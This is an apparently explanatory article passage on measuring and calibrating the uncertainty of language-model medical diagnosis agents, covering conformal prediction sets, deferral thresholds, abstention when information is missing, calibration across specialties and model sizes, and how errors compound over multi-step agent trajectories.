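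Testoni and Calixto built prediction sets from sampled answers to multiple-choice questions. They aimed for 90% coverage, meaning that 90% of the sets would contain the right answer. The table gives their results for three open-weight models on questions about diagnosis. The last column is the share of questions for which at least one sampled answer was right.

| Model | Accuracy of the majority | Coverage | Average set size | Right answer sampled |
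|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 82.3% | 85.2% | 1.09 | 96.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 90.9% | 95.3% | 1.19 | 98.4% |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | 77.3% | 89.7% | 1.44 | 96.6% |

OpenBioLLM-70B was the least accurate but nearly reached the target, because its sets were larger. Llama-3.1-70B missed the target by almost five points.

### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee of conformal prediction is

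$$\Pr\big(Y_{n+1} \in C(X_{n+1})\big) \ge 1-\alpha$$

where $X_{n+1}$ is the new case, $Y_{n+1}$ its right diagnosis and $C(X_{n+1})$ the set. It holds for any model, even a bad one, although a bad model produces large sets. The condition is that the new case and the labeled cases are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. A hospital that labels last year's patients and then opens a trauma unit no longer meets this condition.

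The guaranteed probability is an average over new cases like the labeled ones and over possible draws of the labeled cases, so it need not hold for a particular patient or subgroup. If 90% of patients have common diseases and their prediction sets contain the correct diagnosis 95% of the time, the sets for the other 10% can contain it only 45% of the time and overall coverage will still be 90%. For the same reason, the shortfall for Llama-3.1-70B on diagnosis questions is compatible with the guarantee, and coverage can also fall short in particular specialties.

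A hospital also has only one set of labeled cases, and its actual coverage depends on which cases are in that set. For a target of 80%, coverage is typically off by about 12 percentage points with nine cases and by about one point with 1,000.

### Set size as a signal to defer

A developer can turn prediction sets into a deferral rule by accepting an answer when it is the only one in its set. In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) tested set size as a measure of uncertainty on MedQA and on questions from AMBOSS, a company that makes study material for doctors. Across the models, larger sets generally went with lower accuracy.

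They also gave the models an explicit option to abstain, and removed key information from some questions. Human annotators judged that the model should abstain on 78% of a sample of these incomplete questions, but it abstained on only 13% of those. The percentages are consistent with a sample of just 49 questions, so they are rough, but they suggest that developers shouldn't rely on the model to decide when to defer without a threshold.

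The guarantee doesn't give an error rate for sets that contain a single answer. If sets may miss the correct answer in 5% of cases, and 60% of cases produce a single answer, all the misses could fall among those single answers, and about 8% of them (0.05/0.60) could be wrong.

### ConfAgents

*ConfAgents* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses prediction sets to decide when one agent's answer is enough and when to convene a panel. A main agent answers a multiple-choice question and states a confidence for every option. The system builds a prediction set from these confidences with $\alpha$ = 0.05. If the set contains one option, the system returns it. If it contains several, the main agent recruits assistants from the relevant specialties. The assistants search the Merck Manual, a medical reference, in up to three rounds. The main agent then reads their reports and decides.

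The table gives accuracy and seconds per question on 100-question subsets of MedQA, with two underlying models from 2024. ColaCare and MDAgents are other panel systems.

| System | Accuracy, DeepSeek-V3 | Seconds | Accuracy, GPT-4o | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 65.7% | 6.7 | 56.8% | 1.2 |
| One answer, two examples in the prompt | 63.6% | 5.5 | 72.4% | 1.2 |
| MDAgents | 67.3% | 94.9 | 75.1% | 25.2 |
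| ColaCare | 71.4% | 140.8 | 79.9% | 56.7 |
| ConfAgents | 75.7% | 65.7 | 80.2% | 9.1 |
| ConfAgents, panel for every question | 76.5% | 193.3 | not reported | not reported |

ConfAgents' saving in time and tokens is clearer than its gain in accuracy. With DeepSeek-V3, convening the panel only for uncertain questions used about a third of the time and tokens needed to convene it for every question, and accuracy was less than one percentage point lower. Accuracy on 100 questions typically varies by about four points by chance, so this test is too small to show a difference in accuracy between ConfAgents and ColaCare with GPT-4o. On the medical questions of MMLU, another panel system scored 84.4% with DeepSeek-V3, compared with 80.0% for ConfAgents.

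When Zhao and colleagues also replaced the prediction set with a plain confidence threshold, accuracy dropped to 67.8% and the time rose to 110 seconds. This is weaker evidence for conformal prediction than it seems, because a different threshold would have convened the panel less often.

It is also doubtful that the 95% guarantee applies to ConfAgents. For each case, the system selects the most similar labeled questions, so the case and those questions are no longer exchangeable, as the standard proof requires them to be. Using similar questions may well make the threshold more suitable, but the study would have to measure coverage to show that, and it reports accuracy and cost instead.

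### Whether a set of diagnoses helps

A doctor given a set of three possible diagnoses still has to choose among them, and a set of ten may be useless even if it is certain to contain the right one. The usual reply is that doctors already write a differential diagnosis, a list of the diseases that could explain the findings, before ordering tests. *Uncertainty-Aware Transformers* (2026), which builds prediction sets for small text classifiers, argues that sets with guaranteed coverage can serve as differential diagnoses and keep practitioners from relying too heavily on one prediction.

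The reply is convincing when the set is short and a test can separate its members. For the woman with chest pain, a CT scan can confirm or exclude an embolism, and a second blood test for heart-muscle damage can help with acute coronary syndrome. But a doctor also lists diseases that are unlikely but too dangerous to miss. A tear in the aorta with a probability of 2% belongs on her differential diagnosis, while a conformal set would normally leave it out because the standard score depends only on probability. A developer could add such diseases by a separate rule or give them a lower threshold for inclusion, guided by the penalties in the deferral rule.

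## Cases in which calibration breaks down

Average calibration, like average coverage, can hide failures in small groups of patients. Suppose an agent states 80% confidence for each of 1,000 patients and is right about 800 of them. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero, but it may be right about 779 of 950 ordinary patients (82%) and only 21 of 50 patients with an unusual condition (42%). Its confidence for the patients with the unusual condition is then 38 percentage points too high.

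### Specialty and question type

Testoni and Calixto looked for differences between specialties in 1,810 exam questions. Six common specialties, such as cardiology and pediatrics, had 145 questions each, and five less common ones, such as occupational therapy and speech-language pathology, had 940 in total. They compared token probabilities, the total log-probability of an answer, stated confidence and semantic entropy. Semantic entropy performed best overall, but it required ten answers per question.

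The main tests used a temperature of 0.6. The table gives the results for semantic entropy from a repeat at a temperature of 1.

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 42.2% | 0.868 | 0.101 |
| Mistral-7B | 47.4% | 0.665 | 0.078 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.3% | 0.806 | 0.048 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 60.2% | 0.708 | 0.040 |
| Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B | 66.6% | 0.781 | 0.030 |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | 69.9% | 0.856 | 0.093 |
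| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 76.7% | 0.898 | 0.119 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 77.4% | 0.858 | 0.036 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 78.4% | 0.873 | 0.040 |
| s1.1-32B | 83.7% | 0.852 | 0.081 |

At the lower temperature, Llama-3.2-3B's uncertainty estimates were the best of any model's at separating wrong answers from right ones, and at the higher temperature they were almost as good as the best. When a small model can't answer a question, it probably picks an option more or less at random, and its choice varies when the options change order. The table also shows that calibration can depend heavily on temperature, since DeepSeek-R1-70B was often the best calibrated model at 0.6 and was the worst at 1.

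All ten models scored between 27% and 35% in speech-language pathology, where guessing gives 25%. Most of the large models scored between 83% and 93% in the other four less common specialties. Such uniform failure may point to a fault in the questions or the answer key. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 31% in speech-language pathology with an AUROC of 0.50, yet the average of its ECE and Brier score was 0.016. These figures can't all be right, because an average that low would require high confidence in nearly every right answer and low confidence in nearly every wrong one, which would put the AUROC close to 1.

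In the other ten specialties, GPT-4.1's AUROC ranged from 0.71 in clinical laboratory science to 0.95 in clinical psychology. The clinical psychology figure is based on six or seven errors, so a few different answers could have changed it considerably.

Most of the large models were least accurate on questions about procedures and operations. DeepSeek-R1-70B answered 63% of these correctly, compared with 84% of diagnosis questions and 85% of definition questions. OpenBioLLM-70B, which was fine-tuned on medical text, had the highest accuracy on procedures, at 71.5%, but its uncertainty scores for them had the worst calibration and discrimination of the models compared.

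Specialty may explain much of this drop. The published percentages imply that only about five of the 870 questions from common specialties concerned procedures, so nearly all the procedure questions came from less common specialties. If around 40% of the procedure questions were from speech-language pathology, the near-chance scores in that specialty would account for most of the drop.

### Prediction sets by specialty

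The table gives the coverage of Testoni and Calixto's prediction sets in each of the six common specialties. The target was again 90%.

| Specialty | Llama-3.1-70B | DeepSeek-R1-70B | OpenBioLLM-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiology | 83.4% | 94.5% | 92.4% |
| Gastroenterology | 83.4% | 91.0% | 89.0% |
| Infectious diseases | 83.3% | 92.4% | 86.2% |
| Neurology | 85.4% | 95.2% | 91.0% |
| Obstetrics and gynecology | 89.7% | 93.1% | 89.7% |
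| Pediatrics | 87.6% | 96.6% | 92.4% |
| All six | 85.5% | 93.8% | 90.1% |
| Average set size | 1.08 | 1.18 | 1.40 |

With 145 questions per specialty, chance typically moves coverage by 2.5 percentage points, so most of the differences within a column mean little. For example, OpenBioLLM-70B's 86.2% in infectious diseases could be due to chance. But Llama-3.1-70B's overall shortfall of 4.5 points is too large to be due to chance, which would typically produce a shortfall of about 1.2 points with this many labeled and test questions. The most likely explanation is that the questions used to set the threshold differed from the test questions, which breaks the condition for the conformal guarantee. A hospital could have the same problem without noticing, because the prediction sets would look normal.

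### Warnings in the written reasoning

Repeated sampling is slow, so Testoni and Calixto tried to estimate uncertainty from a single answer. They counted the tokens, self-directed questions and uses of the word "Wait" in the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1-70B and s1.1-32B. A linear formula, fitted on 40% of the questions put to the models, converted these counts into a predicted probability that the answer was correct. On the remaining questions, this score performed better than the token-probability methods and came close to semantic entropy.

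The formula does not transfer between models. Longer reasoning was associated with more errors in both models, but the word "Wait" lowered the predicted chance of a correct answer for DeepSeek-R1-70B and raised it for s1.1-32B. In the less common specialties, the score worked well only for DeepSeek-R1-70B. Computing the score requires the full reasoning, which some providers now hide or encrypt.

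These results still come from exam questions. A cardiologist's real cases differ from exam questions in ways that a breakdown by specialty can't capture, such as how much of the relevant information is missing.

### Missing information

*When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 500 questions from MedMCQA, a set of Indian entrance-exam questions. The first experiment left each question intact but added a warning, ranging from a note that some details might be incomplete to an instruction to answer cautiously. Accuracy and stated confidence barely changed. GPT-5's accuracy went from 82.8% without a warning to 83.6% with the strongest one, and its stated confidence went from 0.81 to 0.80.

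The researchers interpret this as a failure to respond to uncertainty. But a calibrated model should have kept its confidence the same, because the warnings removed no information and the models remained about as accurate as before. The experiment does show that such warnings are a poor remedy for overconfidence. GPT-4o's confidence stayed 9 points above its accuracy even with the strongest warning. GPT-4o-mini responded somewhat more, and its wrong answers with confidence of at least 0.8 fell from 24.8% to 16.2% of all questions.

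In the second experiment, the researchers replaced the right option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer", so every other choice was wrong. The last column of the table, calculated from their figures, is the share of wrong answers that a confidence threshold of 0.8 would have stopped.

| Model | Abstained | Wrong answers | Mean confidence | Wrong and confident | Stopped by threshold |
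|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 61.8% | 0.86 | 42.8% | 31% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 36.8% | 63.2% | 0.87 | 42.4% | 33% |
| GPT-5 | 19.2% | 80.8% | 0.69 | 18.6% | 77% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.8% | 76.2% | 1.00 | 76.0% | under 1% |

(The results for the fifth model, LLaMA-3-8B, are inconsistent because they include more confident wrong answers than wrong answers in total.) GPT-5 abstained half as often as GPT-4o, but its stated confidence dropped by 12 points when the right option was removed. GPT-5 would therefore look worse than GPT-4o in a system that relied on the model to choose the abstention option, but much better in one that applied a threshold to its stated confidence.

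Removing an answer option is also different from removing a clinical fact. If an exam question fully describes a pulmonary embolism but the answer list omits it, the list is wrong even though the question contains enough information for the diagnosis. A model could then reasonably reject the statement that information is missing.

The wording of the abstention option does matter, according to *CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026). The study tested 17 models on three question sets in which an abstention option replaced the right answer. On difficult published cases with three wrong options, GPT-5.2 chose "None of the Above" about half the time, "I don't know" 25% of the time and "I need assistance" 20% of the time, although abstaining was correct in all three versions. A developer who wants an agent to defer might therefore do better to offer "none of these diagnoses fits" and have the software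 pass the case to a doctor than to ask the model to request help.

A newer model did much better in a small test. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 answered 92 of 100 MedQA questions correctly. When the researchers removed the right answer or the context needed to find it, the model chose the abstention option for 82 questions in one condition and 80 in the other. The prompt included a note that one option allowed for a missing answer or missing information, which probably helped, but the model still gave an unsupported answer about one time in five.

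### Training a model to recognize insufficient evidence

ConfiDx addresses real gaps in a patient's record more directly. It is presented in *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The team fine-tuned four open-weight models with 70 billion parameters on 17,057 notes from a Boston hospital, covering 12 diseases of the heart, liver and hormone system. They collected the official diagnostic criteria for each disease and, in half of the notes, masked some of the evidence that met them. ConfiDx had to name the likeliest diagnosis, say whether the evidence was sufficient, and explain both judgments. It returns a yes-or-no flag for insufficient evidence, not a probability, so calibration in the usual sense does not apply.

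Before fine-tuning, the best of the four models scored 5.7% on recognizing insufficient evidence. Fine-tuning raised the scores to between 59% and 66%. Half of the notes were incomplete, and guessing at random would have been right about 50% of the time. The 5.7% is therefore probably the share of incomplete notes that the model flagged, which would mean that it treated almost every note as sufficient.

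ConfiDx performed worse on unfamiliar notes. Its average score was 47% for six diseases left out of the training data and 50% at a second hospital, in Minnesota, whose notes were much shorter. F1, which also penalizes false alarms, was between 0.64 and 0.71 on the original test notes, 0.50 for the unseen diseases and 0.57 at the second hospital. If the score measures the share of incomplete notes flagged, only about 53% of the notes flagged for unseen diseases were incomplete, hardly better than flagging at random. ConfiDx seems to have learned what complete evidence looks like for particular diseases more than how to notice gaps in general.

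Zhou and colleagues also compared ConfiDx with five commercial or very large models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, on published case reports. On one set, the large models were right 45% to 65% of the time about whether the evidence was sufficient, even though they were given the correct diagnosis and its criteria. ConfiDx was right 80% to 90% of the time. That set had only 20 reports, and newer models may do better.

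The team then tested ConfiDx with medical experts on 200 notes about the unseen diseases. The experts gave the model their diagnosis, read its output and made a final judgment. With the model, they recognized insufficient evidence 10.7% better and explained it 26.3% better than experts working alone. Their diagnoses did not become substantially more accurate, and experts alone outperformed ConfiDx alone on every task.

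The model's disagreements with the experts were informative. The experts' first diagnosis was right in 162 of the 200 cases.

| | Expert right | Expert wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ConfiDx agreed | 148 | 10 |
| ConfiDx disagreed | 14 | 28 |

ConfiDx was given the expert's diagnosis before it produced its own. When it agreed with the expert, the expert was right 94% of the time, compared with 33% when it disagreed. Deferring the 42 disputed cases would have sent 28 of the expert's 38 errors to a second doctor. On its own, however, ConfiDx correctly diagnosed fewer than 30% of unseen diseases, so much of the agreement probably came from following the expert. A hospital could not treat that agreement as an independent second opinion.

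### Disagreement among experts

Doctors can disagree even when the record is complete, for example when guidelines conflict or when two treatments suit patients with different priorities. Variation in a model's repeated answers may correctly reflect that the question is open, or it may occur because the model lacks knowledge that every specialist has. The table shows four invented cases, comparing ten specialists' choices between ordering a test and waiting with ten sampled answers from a model.

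| Situation | Specialists | Sampled answers | Entropy (nats) | Useful next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open question | 5–5 | 5–5 | 0.69 | Discuss the choice with the patient |
| Gap in the model's knowledge | 10–0 | 5–5 | 0.69 | Search the guidelines |
| Disagreement the model misses | 5–5 | 10–0 | 0 | Consult another model or a doctor |
| Settled question | 10–0 | 10–0 | 0 | Act on the answer |

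The entropy is identical in the first two cases and in the last two, so no entropy threshold can separate the cases in either pair. The entropy formula uses only the model's answers, but the cases in each pair differ in what the specialists think. Repeated sampling uses a single network, so it cannot split the entropy into aleatoric and epistemic parts.

An agent could gather more evidence and sample again. If ten answers split evenly before a guideline search and agree after it, a gap in the model's knowledge probably caused the split. If the answers still split, the question may have no settled answer. This test can mislead, because retrieved text can also make a model give the same wrong answer more consistently.

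Disagreement among specialists also makes calibration harder to define. Suppose 60% of specialists would order a test in each of 100 cases, and an agent recommends it every time with 60% confidence. If the evaluator counts the majority view as correct, the agent is always right and its ECE is 0.40. An agent that reported 100% confidence would have an ECE of zero but would hide the disagreement. If the evaluator instead compares each recommendation with that of one randomly chosen specialist, the first agent is calibrated and the second is overconfident by 40 percentage points. Most exam questions have a single answer key, so calibrating a model on them can train it to report high confidence even when specialists disagree, and patients would want to know about that doubt.

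An Israeli study in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* found that models made more errors in cases where doctors disagree. Researchers at Clalit Health Services and Ben-Gurion University turned 15 recommendations from Choosing Wisely, a campaign against unnecessary tests and treatments, into 225 scenarios (Blizovsky, 2026, *מודלי שפה ממליצים רק לעתים רחוקות על בדיקות מיותרות*, in Hebrew). In some scenarios the patient needed no intervention, and in matching versions added details justified one, so the test can detect a model that advises against every intervention.

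In *AI chatbots can identify unnecessary medical tests* (Swan, 2026), the six models correctly advised against unnecessary care in 94.6% of cases and wrongly advised against necessary care in 0.6%. But they recommended unnecessary electrocardiograms in 28.3% of responses about low-risk patients, and unnecessary thyroid ultrasounds in 42.8% of responses about small nodules found by chance. The ultrasound rate is about eight times the overall rate of 5.4%.

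The models also disagreed on the same cases, with rates of unnecessary testing from below 10% to 80%. If one model recommends a test in 10% of its answers and another in 80%, their entropies are 0.33 and 0.50 nats, so they appear fairly sure of opposite conclusions. Pooling equal numbers of answers from both gives a rate of 45% and an entropy of 0.69 nats. Asking models from several companies can therefore reveal disagreement that repeated sampling from one model would understate. The reported results cover the models' recommendations but not their confidence, so they do not show whether any model was less sure in the disputed cases.

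### Rare diseases, patient groups and other hospitals

A model can lose its calibration at a new hospital even if neither the model nor the disease has changed, because the disease may be more or less common there. In the earlier D-dimer example, a high result raised the probability of an embolism to 32% where 20% of patients had one, but only to 9% where 5% did. An agent calibrated at the first site would overestimate the risk at the second by 23 percentage points, though it would still rank the patients correctly. If $\pi$ is the share of patients with the disease, the correction is

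$$\text{odds}_{\text{new}} = \text{odds}_{\text{old}} \times \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}/(1-\pi_{\text{new}})}{\pi_{\text{old}}/(1-\pi_{\text{old}})}$$

Here the old odds of 0.475 become 0.10, a probability of 9%. The correction assumes that patients with the disease look the same at both sites, and that patients without it do too. A different laboratory method or style of note-taking would break that assumption, and adjusting for prevalence could not correct the resulting error.

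Rare diseases are hard for a model to learn about, and its calibration on them is also hard to measure. If the true accuracy in a group is 80%, a hospital needs 64 labeled cases to reduce the standard error of the observed accuracy to 5 percentage points. If a condition affects 2% of its patients, the hospital would have to label about 3,200 consecutive cases to find 64 with the condition. Pooling cases from several hospitals would help, but would combine data with different prevalences and record-keeping practices.

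The results for ConfiDx suggest that models recognize missing evidence less well on new diseases and at new sites. Exams on uncommon specialties are a poor substitute for tests on rare diseases because many of the exam questions are easy. For example, most of the models Testoni and Calixto tested were more accurate in biomedical engineering than in cardiology.

There is some evidence that a patient's background can change a model's answer when it should not. *SDoH-Aware Narrative Anchoring Bias in Medical LLMs for Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support* (2026) paired the same medical questions with different patient personas based on social circumstances. The largest of three small Qwen2.5 models, with 7 billion parameters, gave consistent answers across personas in at most 58% of cases. Repeated sampling would not reveal this instability if every sample used the same patient description.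 A developer could detect it by varying details that should not matter and counting how often the advice changes.

That study measured accuracy and consistency, not calibration. Testoni and Calixto did not divide their results by patient group, and ConfiDx produces no probabilities to calibrate. None of the three studies therefore shows whether an agent's 80% estimates are correct as often for women as for men, or as often for patients whose notes are in a second language as for other patients. A hospital would have to check this on its own records.

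### Larger models

Larger models usually answer more questions correctly, but they are not reliably better calibrated. In *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026) tested eight open-weight models of different sizes on questions about medical images. They sampled 20 answers per question and used the agreement among them as the confidence estimate.

| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | ECE |
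|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 56.2% | 86.0% | 0.316 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 60.5% | 94.3% | 0.340 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.1% | 95.4% | 0.307 |
| InternVL3-2B | 55.4% | 77.4% | 0.227 |
| InternVL3-8B | 61.8% | 81.1% | 0.204 |
| InternVL3-38B | 54.9% | 76.7% | 0.231 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 43.4% | 64.0% | 0.213 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 47.2% | 75.1% | 0.285 |

Every model was overconfident by at least 19 percentage points. In comparisons between neighboring sizes within each model family, the larger model was better calibrated in eight and worse in seven. Each comparison covered one kind of question and used expected calibration error with an equal number of answers in each bin.

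Overconfidence was greater on open-ended questions than on those with fixed answers such as yes or no. This complicates the idea that agreement is better calibrated for free text because free-text answers can differ in more ways. However, for two of the models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, agreement ranked errors better on open-ended questions.

Byun and colleagues also improved the ranking by adding a score for how likely it was that the model had answered from habit without using the image. Combining this score with confidence raised the AUROC by an average of 5.3 percentage points, whereas ordinary recalibration left it essentially unchanged.

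*Confident but Unreliable* (2026) tested models on questions about brain MRI scans and found that the most accurate one, Gemma-4-12B, was also the most confident when wrong. It answered 67% of the questions correctly, and its stated confidence averaged 97% on the rest. Errors with a stated confidence of at least 80% made up 33% of its answers, the lowest share of any model tested, but its total error rate was also 33%. A confidence threshold of 80% would therefore have stopped almost none of its errors. Gemma-4-12B processes images differently from the other models, so the result can't be attributed to its size.

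In other results, larger models are better calibrated, so scale does not always make models more overconfident. In Testoni and Calixto's table, the larger Llama models have a lower ECE than the smaller ones. In the exam test by Boie, Reis and colleagues, GPT-5 was better calibrated than its smaller versions.

Guo and colleagues found that the gap in accuracy between choosing the right answer when it is present and abstaining when it is absent generally widened with model size. Part of this is arithmetic, because a model that guesses among four options scores 25% on both tasks and has no gap. A larger model that scored 80% and 40% would be better at both but have a gap of 40 points. Abstention remained poor even in large models, which is a more useful finding for a hospital.

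Wind and colleagues used their radiology questions to test the assumption that more accurate systems are safer. They varied the supporting text given to the models. The table gives averages over the 34 models, with harmful errors as a share of all answers.

| Supporting text | Accuracy | Harmful errors | Harmful errors with at least 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
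| Retrieved passages | 76.0% | 9.6% | 5.7% |
| Report from a search agent | 78.1% | 10.3% | 8.0% |
| As many retrieved passages as fit | 74.0% | 10.6% | 6.0% |
| Evidence written by clinicians | 94.1% | 2.6% | 1.6% |
| The same with one distracting sentence | 92.5% | 3.5% | 2.3% |

The agent's reports raised accuracy by 4.6 points over the questions alone but left the overall rate of confident harmful errors unchanged. That rate fell in 14 models and rose in 18. The clinicians' evidence reduced it in all 34 models, but they knew the answers when they wrote it, so no hospital could provide such evidence in practice. Adding one distracting sentence then raised the rate by almost half, while accuracy fell by only 1.6 points.

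More accurate models were also more confident when wrong, by about 4 percentage points for each additional 10 points of accuracy. This trend combines all the models and all the kinds of supporting text, and the models differed in training and design as well as size, so it does not isolate an effect of size. The supporting text explained 38% of the variation in confident harmful errors, compared with 17% for the model family.

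When the models answered without supporting text, the 15 worst questions accounted for at least a third of all harmful errors, and between 53% and 97% of the models made a harmful error on each one. A larger model would often make the same errors. A hospital that found similar cases in its own records could send them straight to a doctor, regardless of the agent's stated confidence.

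## From one answer to a sequence of actions

Unlike a model answering a single exam question, an agent acts on its earlier conclusions, so one error can lead to others. Suppose the woman with chest pain has pneumonia, partly hidden behind her heart on the X-ray, and the classifier's estimate of 0.10 is too low. Since pneumonia seems unlikely, the agent orders a D-dimer test to look for a clot. It takes the high result as a sign of a clot, although infection also raises D-dimer, and recommends a CT scan of the lung arteries. Each step would be sensible if her lungs were clear, so the agent can remain confident while moving further from the right diagnosis. The scan would probably reveal the mistake, but only hours later and perhaps after she had been given a blood thinner.

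The stated 80% also depends on the misreading. Suppose the other findings make an embolism 85% likely if the lungs are clear and 35% likely if they show pneumonia. With the classifier's 0.10 probability of pneumonia, the probability of an embolism is 0.90 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.35 = 0.80. If the agent's summary replaces the 0.10 with "lungs clear", the probability of an embolism rises to 0.85. If the classifier is badly calibrated and 40% of films like hers show pneumonia, the correct figure is 0.60 × 0.85 + 0.40 × 0.35 = 0.65.

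### Why calibrated steps do not make a calibrated trajectory

Suppose a case takes several steps, each step is right 90% of the time, and the final advice is right only if every step is right. The table shows how often the whole sequence succeeds.

| How errors fall | Five steps | Ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Never two in the same case | 50% | 0% |
| Independently | 59% | 35% |
| Always in the same cases | 90% | 90% |

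An agent that states 90% confidence at every step is perfectly calibrated at each one in all three situations, so we cannot tell the situations apart from its step scores.

Lin and colleagues prove this with a two-step task and a fair coin. In one version, both steps succeed if the coin lands heads. Each step succeeds half the time, so a stated confidence of 50% in each step is calibrated. The product of the two confidences is 25%, but the task succeeds 50% of the time. In the other version, the first step succeeds on heads and the second on tails. The step confidences are still calibrated and their product is still 25%, but the task never succeeds.

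For two steps with success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ and a correlation $\rho$ between their outcomes, the chance that both succeed is

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}$$

If two steps are each 90% likely to be correct, the probability that both are correct is 0.81 + 0.09ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their correctness. With more than two steps, pairwise correlations are not enough to determine the probability that all are correct.

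Multiplying the step probabilities gives the exact chance that the whole trajectory succeeds if each one is the chance that a step succeeds given that all earlier steps have succeeded. Suppose the classifier reads the X-ray correctly in 90% of cases, and each of four later steps is right 98% of the time after a correct reading but only 18% of the time after a misreading. Each later step is then right in 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.18 = 90% of all cases. The whole trajectory succeeds in 0.9 × 0.98⁴ = 83% of cases, compared with 0.9⁵ = 59% if errors were independent. An agent that states 90% confidence at every step is calibrated at each one across all cases, but after a misreading each later step is wrong 82% of the time.

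These calculations assume that one failed step ruins the case, but an agent can recover by repeating a failed search or revising its diagnosis after a new result.

Lin and colleagues measured how errors cluster in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks such as putting a clean mug on a desk. A built-in planner calculates the shortest way to finish, and the researchers counted a step as right if it did not lengthen that plan. For the open-weight model Qwen3.5-9B, multiplying the success rates of the first 20 steps predicts that 49% of attempts will contain no wrong step, but 62% contained none. Over 50 steps, the prediction was 14% and the actual figure was 27%.

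Dependence between errors therefore makes the product too low in this task. Overconfidence makes it too high, and the effect grows with every step. If an agent states 95% confidence at each of five steps but is right 85% of the time, and errors are independent, the product is 77% but the actual success rate is 44%. When Lin and colleagues chained four unrelated questions together, ECE rose from 0.16–0.20 for the single answers to 0.36–0.53 for the chain. In the one condition where errors were measurably correlated, overconfidence had about ten times the effect of the correlation.

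### Combining the step scores

Developers usually reduce the step scores to one number with a simple rule. The table applies four rules to three invented trajectories.

| Rule | Four steps at 0.95, then one at 0.60 mid-case | Five steps at 0.88 | Twenty steps at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| Minimum | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Average | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Last step | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.95 |

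The first trajectory has a doubtful X-ray reading among otherwise confident steps. The minimum shows this clearly, the average obscures it, and the last step's score does not reflect it. The product is lowest for the longest trajectory, even though none of its steps is doubtful.

The product is closely related to the total uncertainty that Oh, Park and colleagues (2026) define in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*, which is the sum of the uncertainties of every action and every reply from a user or tool. If the uncertainty of a step is the negative logarithm of its confidence, adding the uncertainties is equivalent to multiplying the confidences. This total can never fall as a case goes on, but a good question or test should reduce doubt about the diagnosis. Oh and colleagues therefore argue that simple totals and averages may not suit agents that gather information.

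The product can also look useful merely because it falls as trajectories get longer. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, tested this with GPT-5.1 on ALFWorld, where failed attempts tend to be long. The product of the stated confidences predicted success with an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.96, depending on the prompt. Replacing every confidence with a random number gave 0.92 to 0.94, and using only 1 divided by the number of steps gave 0.96 to 0.99. (Matsnev's formula takes a root that should remove most of the effect of length, but random numbers could hardly have done so well with that formula, so these figures probably come from the plain product.)

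A developer can instead learn from past cases how much each step or signal should count. The clinical agent in *MedTRACE* (2026) calculates its confidence as

$$c = \sigma\!\left(\frac{w_1 \ell + w_2 S + w_3 Q - w_4 C + b}{T}\right)$$

where $\ell$ is the log-odds of the leading diagnosis, $S$ is the support for it, $Q$ is how completely the agent has gathered the evidence, and $C$ is the conflicting evidence. The function $\sigma$ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1, and training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. A high probability with an important test still missing can therefore produce a low confidence. The system refers the case to a human if $c$ is too low, if the conflict is too strong, or if the agent runs out of steps.

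Learning the weights requires completed cases with known outcomes. In an experiment by Lin and colleagues on general-knowledge questions, 25 labeled trajectories gave better calibration than raw stated confidence about three-quarters of the time, and 200 almost always did. More labels did not improve the ranking of successes and failures. In a hospital, 200 cases might also include only a few serious errors to learn from.

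### Running the whole case again

Rerunning the whole trajectory also tests the agent's choice of questions and tools, which measuring sample consistency on a fixed case file does not. Agreement between runs can then mean the same closing message, the same tools, the same order of tool use, or the same final outcome.

The amount of computation grows with both the number of runs and their length. Ten runs of a 20-step case require 200 steps, and each step may include long reasoning or a search. Rerunning the case also does not expose every early error. If the X-ray classifier misreads a film and returns 0.10 every time, all ten runs will contain that error. Detecting it would take a second classifier, a radiologist or another film.

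Some actions also cannot be repeated under the same conditions. A patient who has received a blood thinner is no longer in the same state as before the decision. Ten CT scans would expose the patient to ten doses of radiation, and a patient who answers the same question ten times may start to answer differently. Lin and colleagues point out that software agents have the same problem, because sending a message or deleting a file changes the environment for the next run.

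Replaying a case from stored records avoids harm to the patient but limits the agent to tests that the patient actually had. Wu and Rus (2026) assembled emergency cases from hospital records in *Safe to Stop?*, and any request for a test outside those records returns a message that no result exists. A simulated patient can answer new questions, but its own variation adds to the agent's. The remaining option is to keep the history fixed and sample only the next action. Bouchard and Chauhan (2026) tried this in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* with GPT-4o-mini on airline bookings. The method predicted success with an AUROC of at most 0.588, and they judged full reruns to be a stronger signal. Sampling only the next action is safest for a patient but therefore seems less informative than full reruns, though this comparison covers one model and 50 non-clinical tasks.

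### Stated confidence compared with the step number

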